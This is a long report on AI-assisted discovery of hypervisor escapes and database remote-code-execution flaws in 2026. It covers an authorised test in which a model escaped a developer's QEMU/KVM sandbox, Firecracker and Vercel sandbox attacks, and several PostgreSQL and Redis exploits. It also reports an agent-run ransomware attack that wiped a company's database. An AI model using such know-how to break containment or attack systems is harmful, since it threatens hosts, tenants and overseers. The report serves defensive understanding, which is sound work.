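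Rust's memory protection has gaps because a hypervisor has to work with hardware, which uses only raw memory addresses. Rust therefore lets programmers mark some operations as "unsafe" and handle addresses directly. Mythos Preview found the flaw in one of these operations. The flaw could let a malicious guest write past the end of a block of memory in the hypervisor's process on the host.

Carlini and colleagues thought it would be easy to crash the host this way, which would harm everyone with a guest on it, and that the flaw might conceivably be part of an exploit chain. But the model never ran code on the host or reached another guest. Its success with Linux kernel flaws in the same weeks suggests that hypervisors were still considerably harder for it, although one failed case is weak evidence. Anthropic withheld the program's name because the flaw had no fix yet.

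### Three rounds against one developer's machine

Trail of Bits tested whether an AI model could carry out a complete escape, using its preview access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security model from OpenAI. The company's tester, whom CyberInsider names as Artem Dinaburg, had the model attack the kind of virtual machine he would normally use to contain an untrusted program. The guest ran under QEMU and KVM on his own development machine, which had an AMD processor and Debian 12, an older but still supported version of Linux. He told the agent that it was in a competition and would win by breaking out of the guest and reading a particular file on the host. The agent could do anything inside the guest, and it could download source code and research papers.

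In the first round, the host lacked the fix for Januscape, which had become public a few weeks earlier. After about an hour, the whole machine froze. Dinaburg saw from what remained on the screen that the agent had identified the flaw, written its own exploit and tried it. He counted the round as a win for the model and has no doubt that a little more work would have produced an escape. He may be right, but the public demonstration of Januscape also only froze the host. Trail of Bits writes that the model escaped three times, but that count includes this crash.

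Dinaburg then installed every kernel update that Debian offered and let the agent try again, and this time it escaped. It used two flaws in the networking library that the library's developers had already fixed. One had a CVE number, but Debian 12 was still shipping a vulnerable version. The developers had fixed the other as an ordinary bug, without a CVE number, so an administrator who watched only for security notices would have missed it.

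For the third round, he downloaded the newest source code of QEMU and the networking library and built a version with only the features he needed. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours. It found a print service on the host with a known flaw, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program may touch, kept the agent from reaching the file it wanted. It then tried to exploit weaknesses in the processor but gave up because the results were too unreliable. Finally, it examined the source code of the kernel, QEMU and their libraries, found several zero-days and built a reliable escape.

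The third round's final exploit combined three zero-days with one flaw that the kernel's developers had fixed but Debian had not, again because nobody had recognised it as a security problem. Dinaburg had replaced the software that imitates the devices but was still using his distribution's kernel. Trail of Bits reported the new flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed some by the time the company published.

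Dinaburg gave the agent very little guidance. He set the goal, asked for a log of its findings and updated the software between rounds. Otherwise, he mainly restarted the computer by hand when the agent froze it. By contrast, when Qualys found the XFS flaw a few weeks earlier, researchers had to narrow Mythos Preview's search over several rounds. Tokarev's estimate of two or three steps, made less than a year before, no longer described the best models.

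It is less certain how far this result applies to a commercial cloud. The test used one machine, and Trail of Bits reports one success in each of the last two rounds but no success rate. The machine was a developer's computer, which exposes more software than a cloud host should, such as the print service. Dinaburg had also switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, but this probably made little difference, because the agent's attempt to use those flaws failed and the final exploit did not rely on them.

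The agent's starting point matters more. It ran on the host and connected to the guest from there, because Dinaburg expected failed attempts to crash the guest and did not want to lose the agent each time. He reasoned that he could check the finished exploit for cheating. That check would catch an agent that had opened the file from outside the guest, but an agent on the host can still find out exactly which versions are installed and how the machine is configured. A tenant attacking a real cloud would have to guess much of this from inside the guest.

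A tenant would also have trouble freezing the host repeatedly without being noticed. Dinaburg restarted his machine and let the agent continue, but a provider would investigate why its hosts kept failing and which customer had been on all of them. An attacker could avoid this by practising on a private copy of the target, which is easy if the software is open source but much harder if the provider built its own.

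These objections apply less to Dinaburg's intended use, which was to keep a capable agent away from the rest of his computer. Many developers have a similar set-up with similarly old software. He advises them to treat such an agent like a skilled and persistent human intruder, and to stop assuming that an ordinary virtual machine will contain it.

### Firecracker and the Vercel challenge

Dinaburg also ran the agent against Firecracker, but it did not escape. AWS built Firecracker to run many customers' small programs on shared machines, and keeps its virtual machines, called microVMs, as simple as possible. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) explains that a companion program, the jailer, encloses each microVM in further Linux restrictions, as a second line of defence in case somebody escapes the microVM. The bulletin also announces a flaw in the jailer that could lead to files on the host being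 overwritten.

The agent froze the machine through flaws in the host's Linux kernel, all of which the kernel's developers had already fixed. Dinaburg thinks the agent might have escaped with more time, but he considers Firecracker a substantially harder target than QEMU. The freezes suggested that the weakness was in the host's kernel. Firecracker replaces QEMU, the program that imitates the devices, but it still relies on KVM and the rest of that kernel.

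Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, depends on this arrangement for Vercel Sandbox, a service that runs code customers do not trust, such as code written by AI agents. Vercel (2026) describes a design in which the code runs in a container inside a Firecracker microVM, which has its own kernel and runs on a physical machine that Vercel rents from Amazon. Vercel counts only the microVM as a barrier and assumes that an attacker has full control of everything inside it. A firewall on the host, where code in the sandbox cannot alter it, controls which network connections the code may make.

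Before inviting outsiders to attack the service, Vercel's chief technology officer tried an open-weight AI model with no safeguards. The model did not escape, but it examined the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine for testing, and wrote a program to send the target many unusual inputs. From 18 August to 1 September 2026, Vercel offered researchers up to $50,000 for each successful report, from a pool of $1 million, and required them to demonstrate every attack on the live service.

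On 3 October, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed that the researcher Paulos Yibelo had found a zero-day. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) gives the reported payment as the full $50,000. Yibelo said he had gone from a guest to root on the host. The Hacker News published the details on 15 October in *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), which makes clear that he had not done all of this on Vercel's own machines.

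The flaw, CVE-2026-99999 or PwnEscape, allowed code in a guest to read the host's memory, crash the host or run code on it. In its report on the challenge, Vercel confirmed that a guest could read host memory on its live service. Each packet the guest sent could return about 32 bytes, and there was no limit on the number of packets, so a million of them could have returned about 32 megabytes. Vercel said nobody in the challenge had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data.

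Yibelo crashed a host and took control of one only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. He described the result as "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment." In production, Vercel confirmed only a serious leak across the boundary. The complete escape may also work there, given how closely his machines copied the service, but a live service can differ from a copy in ways that stop an exploit.

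Yibelo's company, pwn.ai, relied heavily on AI. Its own system tracked ideas, failed attempts and test results over long research sessions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the "primary reasoning engine". Yibelo told The Hacker News that his team directed the investigation, challenged the model's findings and tested the interesting ones on real kernels. Humans did more here than in Dinaburg's test, where a model of the same generation worked almost alone and failed to escape Firecracker. Human direction may well explain the different outcomes, but the models also differed, and the pwn.ai team may have spent far longer on the problem.

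The later account places PwnEscape in the Linux kernel's general networking code, which handled packets from the guests. Rauch had earlier called it a flaw in KVM, and Firerun repeated this before the details were public. Firecracker itself had not failed, and pwn.ai found nothing wrong with Vercel's configuration, which it considered stricter than the industry norm. Vercel pointed out that other large clouds rely on the same layer of Linux, so the risk went well beyond its own service.

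This limits how much protection a small hypervisor can provide. Firecracker reduces the amount of code that imitates devices, the kind of code in which Dinaburg's agent found several flaws in QEMU. But the kernel below it is still Linux, with all the networking code that Linux needs for other purposes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *AI Code Sandboxes*, which compares five products on six properties, including how much of the host each product exposes, its record of past flaws and how quickly its developers release fixes. They found that no single property was enough to rank the products.

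The kernel's maintainers rated PwnEscape 9.3 out of 10. An attacker must already be running code in a guest to exploit it, so an outsider cannot do so by sending packets over the internet. In mid-October there was no sign of its use in a real attack. Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the fix, which is deliberately partial and which he calls "a defence in depth measure".

In early November, pwn.ai published another demonstration, this one against Firecracker. OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026), a Russian news report, says the demonstration used PwnEscape to leave the microVM and run code as root on the host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* also attributes the breakout to the host's kernel. Tsirkin's fix had been public for more than three weeks by then, but it protected only hosts whose operators had installed it.

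## Database takeover and remote code execution

A customer of a managed database starts with much less access than someone who rents a virtual machine. The customer never logs in to the server and cannot replace any of its software. But a database account lets the customer send commands to a large program, parts of which are more than twenty years old.

### Why a database engine is exposed

Most database engines take commands in SQL, a language for storing, searching and combining data. One query can search several tables, do arithmetic on the results and call functions that other users wrote. The engine reads the query, plans an efficient way to answer it and carries out the plan. Much of the code that does this is written in C and C++, so it can contain the same kinds of memory errors as a kernel.

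Permissions do not protect the code that reads and analyses queries. If an account may read only one table, the engine refuses its queries on the others, but only after reading and analysing them. The Hacker News' *Researcher Demonstrates Database RCE Exploits Affecting PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle* (2026) reports this argument from Zheng Yu, a researcher at the company Depthfirst. An account with almost no rights can therefore still reach a great deal of the engine.

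A database also has many accounts. The clinic might have one for its website, one for its billing program and one for its backup tool. An attacker who steals the password to any of these accounts can start sending commands to the database.

Extensions add features such as encryption to a database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database engine, an extension written in C runs inside the engine's process. Tokarev (2026) explains in *PostGREShell* that PostgreSQL checks permissions carefully on SQL commands but does not restrict code it has already loaded, so that code can call any internal function. A mistake in an optional extension can therefore be as serious as one in the engine.

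Replication keeps copies of a database up to date on other servers, for backup or to share the work. Backup and monitoring programs that use replication need accounts with a special right to follow changes to the database. According to Tokarev, administrators tend to regard these accounts as low-risk infrastructure.

Providers of managed PostgreSQL services withhold the superuser, PostgreSQL's administrator account, from customers because it can do almost anything on the server. But some features customers want still require superuser privileges. *Breaking the Postgres Superuser Guardrails* (Ince, 2026) describes how managed services briefly use those privileges on a customer's behalf, and how an attacker could exploit that temporary access to work towards control of the underlying machine.

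### Data, administrator rights and code on the server

News reports use "database takeover" for three different outcomes. An attacker may read or change data without permission, become the database's administrator, or run code on the server.

Someone who reads or changes data without permission has bypassed one of the database engine's checks but may have no other control over it. For the clinic, this could already be the worst case, because a thief would want the patients' records. An administrator can read everything, create accounts and change other people's rights.

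An attacker who can run code on the server is no longer limited to what the database language allows. The code normally runs under the database engine's account, which is usually not root, but it can still read the engine's data files and any passwords and keys that account can open. The attacker then needs a local privilege escalation to control the whole machine, and a virtual machine escape to reach the host.

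A PostgreSQL superuser can run operating-system commands, so an attacker who gains that role can run code on the server. Even a flaw that only leaks data can help an attacker take over a system. MongoBleed, a flaw in the database MongoDB, let outsiders without an account read fragments of the server's memory, which could include passwords and keys. The Hacker News' *database security* reports that attackers were already using it in late December 2025, when over 87,000 servers were potentially vulnerable.

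The table sorts the main cases made public in 2026. "None documented" means that published accounts credit people and mention no AI tool, though the finders may have used one.

| Flaw | Access the attacker needed | Outcome | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed cloud database | No account | Reading and changing any data | GPT-6 Astra found and exploited it in a test |
| PostgreSQL CVE-2026-6472 | An account that can create objects | Making another user's queries run the attacker's functions | None documented |
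| cPanel CVE-2026-58048 | A web-hosting customer's account | Database administrator | None documented |
| PostgreSQL CVE-2026-6471 | A replication account | Code on the server, then database administrator | None documented |
| MariaDB CVE-2026-32710 | An ordinary account | A crash, possibly code on the server | Found with an AI tool |
| PostgreSQL CVE-2026-2005 | A way to supply encrypted data | Code on the server | Found with an AI tool |
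| Redis CVE-2026-23479 | A logged-in user, often with no password | Code on the server | Found by an AI tool |
| PostgreSQL CVE-2026-6460 | An account that can create objects | Code on the server | One finder used AI as a tutor, and AI companies also reported it |
| PostgreSQL CVE-2026-116331, MySQL CVE-2026-101786 and a ClickHouse flaw | An ordinary account | Code on the server | None documented |
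| Oracle CVE-2026-114819 and CVE-2026-91609 | No account | Code on the server | None documented |

### Reading and changing data

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model found a flaw in a widely used cloud-based database system during tests by Irregular. The flaw lets an attacker read and modify arbitrary data without logging in. Irregular is still reporting the flaws from these tests to the developers, and neither Irregular nor OpenAI has named the database system.

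The system card describes access to data and does not mention running code on the server. Irregular reports on its own site that Astra found a memory error in a widely deployed open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran code with the privileges of the server process. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several release lines, including the newest available at the time. The two descriptions may refer to the same flaw or to separate ones. Neither company has said which, so this report counts the system card's cloud-database finding only as data access.

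Irregular tested Astra in sandboxes without public internet access, not against a provider's live service. A provider may put a firewall or a login system in front of the engine, which could stop an outsider from exploiting the flaw. Irregular had no success against fully hardened targets, which makes that more plausible but is not evidence about this particular database.

Other failures of the engine's checks do much less damage. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-6472* (2026) describes a missing permission check that let one user make another user's queries run functions the attacker had chosen. The attacker needed an account that could create objects in the database, and the attack stayed inside the engine. The project gave the flaw a severity score of 5.4 and fixed it in May.

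AISLE, a security company that sells an AI code analyser, reported eight flaws in the open-source database engines PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB. Three MySQL flaws could crash a server or make it hang through the messages that servers exchange to keep their copies of the data in sync, and one MariaDB flaw could do the same through the login code. A second MariaDB flaw showed users the definitions of stored procedures they should not have seen, and a third, on Windows, let an attacker add instructions to a command that the engine runs. One PostgreSQL flaw let an attacker insert SQL into the commands that one server sends another during replication, and the other was a memory error.

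AISLE calls its analyser autonomous but credits the discoveries to Pavel Kohout, a researcher using it, and does not say which parts of the work the tool did. It does not report a working takeover from any of the eight flaws, although a memory error can sometimes lead to one. The maintainers have fixed all eight, and PostgreSQL (2026) included its two fixes in the 14 May release.

### Becoming the administrator

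Many shared web hosting companies use cPanel, a control panel through which customers manage their websites and databases. In August 2026, cPanel fixed CVE-2026-58048, which let any customer with access to the database feature run commands as the database administrator. Some databases call that account "root", but it is separate from the machine's root account. The flaw was in the control panel, which ran customers' commands with its own administrator rights, and not in the database engine. The Hacker News reports that the attack might extend to the operating system on some configurations.

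The PostgreSQL flaw CVE-2026-6471 allowed the same outcome by letting an attacker run code on the server. Vladimir Tokarev of Cyera, who had earlier used Claude to search VirtualBox, found that PostgreSQL did not properly check which plug-ins were requested through a replication account. An attacker with such an account could make the database engine load hostile code. That code ran inside the engine's process, where it could turn the account into a superuser and leave several ways to regain access. The mistake dates from 2014, when PostgreSQL introduced the type of replication affected, and only servers with that type enabled are vulnerable.

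The attack was much easier on Windows, where the attacker could do everything over the network if the firewall allowed it. On an ordinary Linux server, the attacker first needed another way to put a file on the machine. Tokarev stresses that more than 39,000 companies use PostgreSQL, but that figure doesn't measure how many ran it in a configuration an attacker could reach and exploit.

Cyera also searched VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, and found 114 malicious PostgreSQL plug-ins. These plug-ins are evidence that criminals attack PostgreSQL with hostile code. They are not evidence that anyone used this flaw, because an attacker who already has superuser rights can load a plug-in without exploiting a flaw.

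Estimates of the flaw's severity differ because people disagree about how much trust a replication account implies. Arghire (2026), in *12-Year-Old PostgreSQL Vulnerability Enables Database, Server Takeover*, describes the attackers as low-privileged, and Tokarev calls the flaw critical, but its official score is 7.2, which is only "high". The lower score makes sense if an organisation grants few replication accounts, but many give them to every backup and monitoring tool.

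Tokarev reported the flaw on 21 February 2026, and the PostgreSQL team confirmed it within a week. PostgreSQL (2026) announced the release containing the fix on 13 August, almost six months after the report. The fix restricts replication to a list of approved plug-ins, which by default omitted two widely used ones. An administrator who installed the update without reading the release notes could find the server refusing a legitimate connection. Tokarev documents no use of AI in finding the flaw.

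### Two flaws from 2005

On 10 and 11 December 2025, the cloud security company Wiz held zeroday.cloud, a contest in London for breaking into open-source software that clouds depend on. Participants exploited two PostgreSQL flaws, CVE-2026-2005 and CVE-2026-2006. The Build's *Two Decades, Two RCEs* dates both flaws to 2005.

CVE-2026-2005 was a memory error in pgcrypto, PostgreSQL's encryption extension. Its finders used Xint Code, the Theori system that also helped find the kernel flaw Copy Fail. dbugs' *Team Xint Code* explains that anyone who could supply encrypted data for the extension to process could run code under the account that runs the database. An outsider might be able to do this even without a database account, if a website passes visitors' encrypted data to the extension. A server that never uses pgcrypto is in much less danger, even if its software is old.

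Security Boulevard's *AI Tools Expose PostgreSQL and MariaDB Flaws Hidden for Decades* attributes the other flaw, CVE-2026-2006, to a different team, and PostgreSQL (2026) credits it to Paul Gerste and Moritz Sanft. No AI role is documented, so the headline somewhat overstates AI's role. If The Build's date is right, two teams at the same contest presented twenty-year-old flaws, one found with an AI tool and the other apparently without. The flaws' age does not show that human researchers could not have found them, because few may have looked at that code.

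Team Xint Code also found CVE-2026-32710, a memory error in MariaDB. A logged-in user could use it to crash the server and, under carefully controlled conditions, might be able to run code on it. Security Boulevard considers it harder to exploit than the PostgreSQL flaws, yet one published severity score for the MariaDB flaw is 9.9, compared with 8.8 for CVE-2026-2005. GitHub scored the MariaDB flaw 8.5.

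PostgreSQL fixed the two flaws on 12 February 2026. According to Hackread's *Wiz ZeroDay.Cloud Event Reveals 20-Year-Old PostgreSQL Vulnerabilities*, the details came out on 4 May, so administrators had nearly three months to update first. Exploit code is now public, and servers that still have not been updated are at much greater risk than before.

### Redis and the missing password

Redis is a fast database that keeps its data in memory, and websites often use it for temporary information such as who is logged in. Team Xint Code's tool found CVE-2026-23479, a use-after-free bug that let a user logged in to Redis run commands on the server. Redis had introduced the bug in version 7.2.0 and fixed it more than two years later, on 5 May 2026. The team published a full technical description on 3 June.

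Redis scores the flaw 7.7, and the National Vulnerability Database scores it 8.8. Both scores take into account that the attacker must be logged in, but Daily Security Review's *AI Tool Uncovers Two-Year-Old Redis RCE CVE-2026-23479* points out that this is often no obstacle. Many Redis installations have no password, and their default user has every permission the exploit needs, so anyone who can reach such a server over the network can use the exploit without a password.

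Published accounts describe the tool as autonomous and credit it with finding the flaw, which is a narrower achievement than writing the exploit. They do not distinguish the tool's work on the exploit from the team's.

In July, another group of researchers said that agents running on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had found zero-days in Redis and built a working remote code execution exploit. They published demonstrations against four versions of Redis. Each demonstration required a logged-in account with permission to use a particular command. Two of the four versions were the security updates that Redis had told users to install in May, so users who had installed them were still vulnerable.

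Redis responded with seven security releases on 23 July and acknowledged that the underlying memory flaws "may lead to remote code execution". Its response confirms that the flaws were real and serious, but the only evidence of how much the agents did without help is the researchers' own account. The demonstrations came out before the fixes, so for a short time anyone could study an attack that no update prevented.

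### Four engines in November

On 18 November 2026, Zheng Yu published exploits for four database products. For PostgreSQL, MySQL and ClickHouse (a database for analysing large amounts of data), he needed only an account with few rights, which could not read any of the application's tables. In each case he used it to run code on the server. This strongly supports his argument that table permissions do not protect the database engine.

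Yu exploited the MySQL flaw from an account that could do little more than create temporary tables, although Oracle, which develops MySQL, had rated the flaw as requiring high privileges. An administrator who relied on Oracle's rating might well have put off the update.

His attack on Oracle's own database needed no account. It combined a flaw in the database with another in the web interface that programs use to connect to it. Oracle rates each flaw as requiring a login to exploit, which may be correct for each one alone. Severity scores describe flaws individually, so they may not reflect what an attacker can achieve by combining them.

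According to The Hacker News, nobody has independently reproduced the full attacks, but the vendors have fixed all five flaws, which is good evidence that the flaws exist. Yu is credited with the work, and AI has no documented part in it. ClickHouse users had been able to install a fix since early September, whereas Oracle fixed its database flaw only one day before Yu published. The ClickHouse flaw has no CVE number, however, so organisations that track updates by CVE number could have missed the fix.

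There was no sign in November that criminals had used any of these exploits. They have easier ways to reach a database. In July, investigators at the security company Huntress found that intruders had used an old technique called SQL injection to get into an organisation's Oracle database. They got in through a search box on the organisation's website, which passed visitors' text to the database without checking it. The website's database account also had more rights than it needed, which the intruders used to run commands on the server, and no update to the database would have prevented this.

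AI agents can also take over a database in easier ways than finding a new flaw in its engine. The security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack that it believes an agent carried out from start to finish. The agent entered through a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications, stole passwords, and encrypted and wiped a company's main database.

### How many databases outsiders can reach

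An attacker must be able to connect to a server to exploit most of these flaws. In an analysis of cloud environments running PostgreSQL, published with the May disclosures, Wiz found that outsiders could reach roughly 45% of deployments directly from the public internet.

That is a high proportion for software that usually needs to connect to only a few other programs. An attacker could take over only some of these servers, because a reachable PostgreSQL server normally requires a password, and it may have the latest fixes or not use the vulnerable extension. Security Boulevard's account gives no sample size or date for the measurement, and a security company's data may not represent clouds in general.

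daily.dev's *AI finds 20 year old bugs in PostgreSQL and MariaDB* gives a second, less reliable figure, saying that Wiz found 80% of cloud PostgreSQL environments "affected". It is unclear what "affected" means here, because every supported version had the flaws until February. The 80% could be the proportion that had not yet updated, or a garbled version of another statistic, such as how many cloud environments use PostgreSQL at all.

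Wiz's analysis, published in June with the technical description of CVE-2026-23479, found Redis in a large majority of cloud environments. The Hacker News reports that most of those instances run without a password, while Daily Security Review says "many". Even "many" is troubling, because a missing password removes the main condition for the attack. A Redis server without a password may be on a private network where only the owner's programs can reach it, but an intruder who breaks into one of those programs can use it to attack the database.

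### One flaw, many finders

PostgreSQL fixed five security flaws in its February release, 11 in May, 28 in August and 52 in November. Jonathan Katz, who drafted the August announcement, wrote that the total number of fixes in that release "was the most I've ever seen (and by far)" (Katz (2026), in *2026-08-13 release announcement draft*).

The tenfold rise in PostgreSQL flaws found between February and November came mostly from people looking harder, and AI clearly played some part in that. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-16239* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in August, that let an ordinary database user run code on the server. In PostgreSQL's *Release Notes*, the project thanks Peter Geoghegan for reporting it and also Ben Morris, "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Another memory error, CVE-2026-14669, had eleven named reporters, including Zheng Yu and a member of OpenAI's Codex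 Security team. The share of flaws that AI found cannot be determined from the counts because the project does not record which tools each reporter used.

The discovery of CVE-2026-6460, a 22-year-old flaw that PostgreSQL fixed on 12 November, involved both human and AI work. The flaw let a user who could create objects in the database run code on the server, and has a severity score of 8.8. In a November 2026 post, Ince writes that he spent June and July breaking PostgreSQL extensions, and that one of those exploits left him wondering how the engine keeps track of data types. He asked Anthropic's model Opus 5 to prepare a course on the subject and spent several days questioning it. The idea that led him to the flaw came later, during a conversation about something else.

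He says that the AI agent taught him and that he made the discovery himself. A benchmark that tests whether a model can find flaws alone would not measure this kind of help. The help may still matter a good deal, because it shortens the years of study a competent security researcher used to need to become an expert on one engine's internals.

Ince was one of many who reported the problem. The release notes reproduced in Releasebot's *Postgresql Updates & Release Notes* credit more than a dozen people and groups, including OpenAI's security researchers, Anthropic's open-source programme and Claude. Some of them may have reported related mistakes rather than the same attack, and many may have used no AI. Still, after escaping public notice for 22 years, the flaw had become one that many people could find within a short time. An attacker could presumably have found it too, but neither PostgreSQL's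 developers nor the US government's cybersecurity agency had reported any attacks by the time of the fix.

To fully protect a server against CVE-2026-6460, administrators have to install the November update and rebuild any extensions written in C. The rebuild is easy to overlook on a server that somebody else set up years ago.

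## Why one flaw can reach many customers

The same PostgreSQL flaw can exist on a clinic's own server and in a service that a thousand clinics share. It is often considered more dangerous in the shared service, and a hypothetical example shows when that is true. Suppose 1,000 clinics each run their own server, with a 1% chance of a break-in each year. On average, intruders get into ten clinics a year. If all 1,000 clinics instead use one shared service with the same 1% chance, and an intruder there reaches every clinic, the average is still ten. But instead of about ten clinics losing their records every year, none do in most years, and all 1,000 do about once a century.

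So sharing does not raise the average number of victims unless the shared service is more likely to fail than a separate one. It might be, because a successful attack on it yields a thousand times as much, which justifies spending far more on the attempt, and because an attacker can start from inside by becoming a customer. But a provider can afford security staff that no clinic could hire. If they cut the chance of failure to 0.2%, the average falls to two clinics. Even then, losing 1,000 clinics on one day may be worse than losing them one by one, because patients would have nowhere else to go.

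The example also assumes that one break-in reaches every customer, and most do not.

### How far each kind of failure spreads

A kernel flaw endangers everyone who shares the kernel. On a cheap hosting plan, that may be every customer on the server, but if a clinic rents a whole virtual machine, only the clinic may be at risk.

A virtual machine escape endangers the other virtual machines on the same host, even those that never use the faulty feature. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, Januscape potentially exposed every virtual machine on an Intel-based server that supported nested virtualisation, whether or not the machine itself was nested. But the provider decides which host each virtual machine runs on, so an attacker targeting a particular clinic would probably have to rent one machine after another and hope that one shared a host with the clinic's.

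A managed database service can fail for all its customers at once, because their queries pass through the same few programs. The service also has to keep a directory of its customers, which could help an attacker find a particular one.

Open-source code spreads a flaw even more widely, because many providers run Linux, KVM and PostgreSQL. An attacker with a Linux exploit still has to get into each provider separately, but all the providers have to repair the flaw at the same time. According to AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026), eight of the company's products needed a fix for Dirty Frag, and AWS did not promise the last fix until 26 May, nearly three weeks after the flaw became public.

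AWS lists Fargate among the services affected by the earlier flaw Copy Fail, while Bugcrowd had treated it as unaffected. Both can be right, because Fargate ran the flawed kernel, but an intruder who became root on it would still have been inside one customer's virtual machine.

Providers also run different versions of Linux. A related flaw, Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), let an attacker break out of a container and become root on the host machine. It did not affect Amazon's version of Linux, which leaves out the part of the kernel that contains the mistake. Google's container service was vulnerable. In mid-July, two months after its first notice, Google announced the fix for its machines running Ubuntu.

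### Cosmos DB in 2021 and 2026

Cosmos DB is a managed database service in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In August 2021, researchers at the security company Wiz found that any Azure customer could obtain the main access keys to other customers' databases, then read, change or delete the data. The flaw was in an optional data analysis feature. Microsoft switched the feature off within 48 hours of the report, according to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, and later notified more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers.

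Nobody has shown that criminals used ChaosDB. Microsoft (2021) concluded that neither outsiders nor the researchers had accessed customer data through it, but Wiz's answer was "We don't know." The flaw had been open for months, and Microsoft had notified only customers affected during about a week of research, so Wiz believed many more customers were at risk. Only Microsoft has the full records needed to settle the question.

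Wiz later found a second, more serious flaw in the same service. *CosmosEscape* (Avrahami and Maman, 2026) describes how a customer's query could escape its restrictions and run code on the gateway, a shared program that carries out queries for many customers. The databases were on other machines, and to open them the gateway had access to a signing key that could retrieve the main access key of any Cosmos DB account, in any region. The signing key also opened the directory of accounts, so an attacker could have looked up a particular organisation and accessed its data.

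Microsoft was also exposed, because its login service Entra ID, its workplace chat program Teams and its AI assistant Copilot all store data in Cosmos DB. Microsoft found no sign that anyone except the researchers had used the flaw, but did not say how many customers could have been affected, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026).

SecurityBuzz's *CosmosEscape Flaw Could Have Exposed Every Azure Cosmos DB Account* reports that Microsoft blocked the way in within 48 hours of Wiz's report in November 2025, but did not finish redesigning the service in all regions until July 2026. The redesign was a much larger job because it had to eliminate a key that the whole service relied on.

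Avrahami and Maman say an early version of Atlas, Wiz's AI tool for vulnerability research, "assisted" them. That could mean a lot of help or very little, so CosmosEscape is weak evidence about what a model could do to such a service alone.

Google's Looker Studio, which turns a customer's data into charts and reports, also had nine cross-customer flaws, together named LeakyLooker. They could have let an attacker run queries on other customers' databases, according to The Hacker News' *New "LeakyLooker" Flaws in Google Looker Studio Could Enable Cross-Tenant SQL Queries* (2026). To exploit one of them, described in Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Zero-Click Cross-Tenant SQL Injection Vulnerability Through Stored Credentials*, an attacker would have needed only permission to view a report. Google fixed all nine, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited them.

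Between February and July 2026, Google announced four more flaws that crossed the boundary between customers. One leaked request logs, one exposed source code, and one could have let a logged-in user take over another customer's code repository. The fourth could have let an outsider with no account run code in other customers' AI projects and steal their models.

These Google flaws were all mistakes, such as missing permission checks, in services built on top of the kernel and hypervisor. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine does not protect against them. Current models may be less reliable at finding logic flaws like these.

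### Multiplying the odds

Providers try to put more than one layer between tenants, so that a single mistake is not enough to let an attacker reach another tenant. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each of two layers. If the layers are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance at the other, the chance of getting through both is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

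If a better AI model raises an attacker's chance of getting through each layer from 10% to 50%, the chance of getting through two layers rises from 1% to 25%, and through three from 0.1% to 12.5%. The attacker is then five times as likely to get through one layer, but 25 times as likely to get through two and 125 times as likely to get through three. A test that measures one layer at a time can therefore greatly understate how much the overall danger has grown.

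Multiplying the chances is valid only if the layers are independent, and the same kernel often enforces both. Google's notice on Copy Fail, for example, lists both privilege escalation and container escape as possible results of that one flaw, so the flaw could defeat both the limits on an ordinary account and the isolation of a container. If every flaw that defeats one layer also defeats the other, the attacker's chance of getting through both is 10%, not 1%. A better model that raises this chance to 50% increases it only fivefold, but the chance was already ten times higher than multiplication suggested.

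Firecracker's second line of defence, the jailer, has some of this weakness. The host's kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions, so an attacker who controls that kernel can get around them.

Layers that share no code can still fail together, because the same attacker faces both. Suppose one attacker in five has a 50% chance of getting through each layer and the other four have no chance. The average chance at each layer is 10%, so if the layers failed independently, 1% of attackers would get through both. The actual figure is 5%, because anyone who gets through the first layer must be one of the capable attackers, who have a 50% chance at the second. AI could have the same effect, because a model that is good at finding memory errors will probably be good at finding them in both layers, even if different teams wrote them.

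The two Cosmos DB flaws show why it helps to enforce network restrictions separately from the system that runs customers' queries. With ChaosDB in 2021, a stolen key did not give an attacker remote access to a database that was closed to the internet, because the network restrictions still held. With CosmosEscape in 2026, the gateway that ran customers' queries also enforced those restrictions, so an attacker who controlled it could reach private databases too, including any that customers had closed off after ChaosDB.

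### Railway and the October attacks

In October 2026, criminals stole customers' secrets through a flaw in a shared system at Railway, which builds and hosts applications for software developers. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that several builds, the jobs that turn code into a running program, could share one virtual machine. On 20 October, an attacker used a previously unknown flaw to partly escape one build's isolation and read some files on that machine.

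One of those files held a credential that the build servers used to identify themselves to other systems. Railway intended it only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it, which let the attacker read records of other builds, including some of their secrets. The attacker also used the credential to copy Railway's source code. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*, the code revealed a badly configured login mechanism, which eventually gave the attacker access to the production database and the information needed to decrypt customers' secrets.

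The attacker obtained and decrypted secrets from at most about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. The attacker seems to have mainly targeted keys for paid AI services, and fraudulent use of stolen keys came to roughly $740,000. An alert reached an engineer six and a half hours after the first exploit, and removing the attacker took about 26 hours in all.

Railway says the attacker tried many routes in parallel, and cites Wiz's view that the attacker was using AI models with their safeguards removed. It is unclear whether a model also found the original flaw. That flaw exposed only some of the files on one virtual machine, but the attack spread because other systems trusted what was in those files. Once the attacker had the source code, AI agents could search for the next weakness much faster than a person could.

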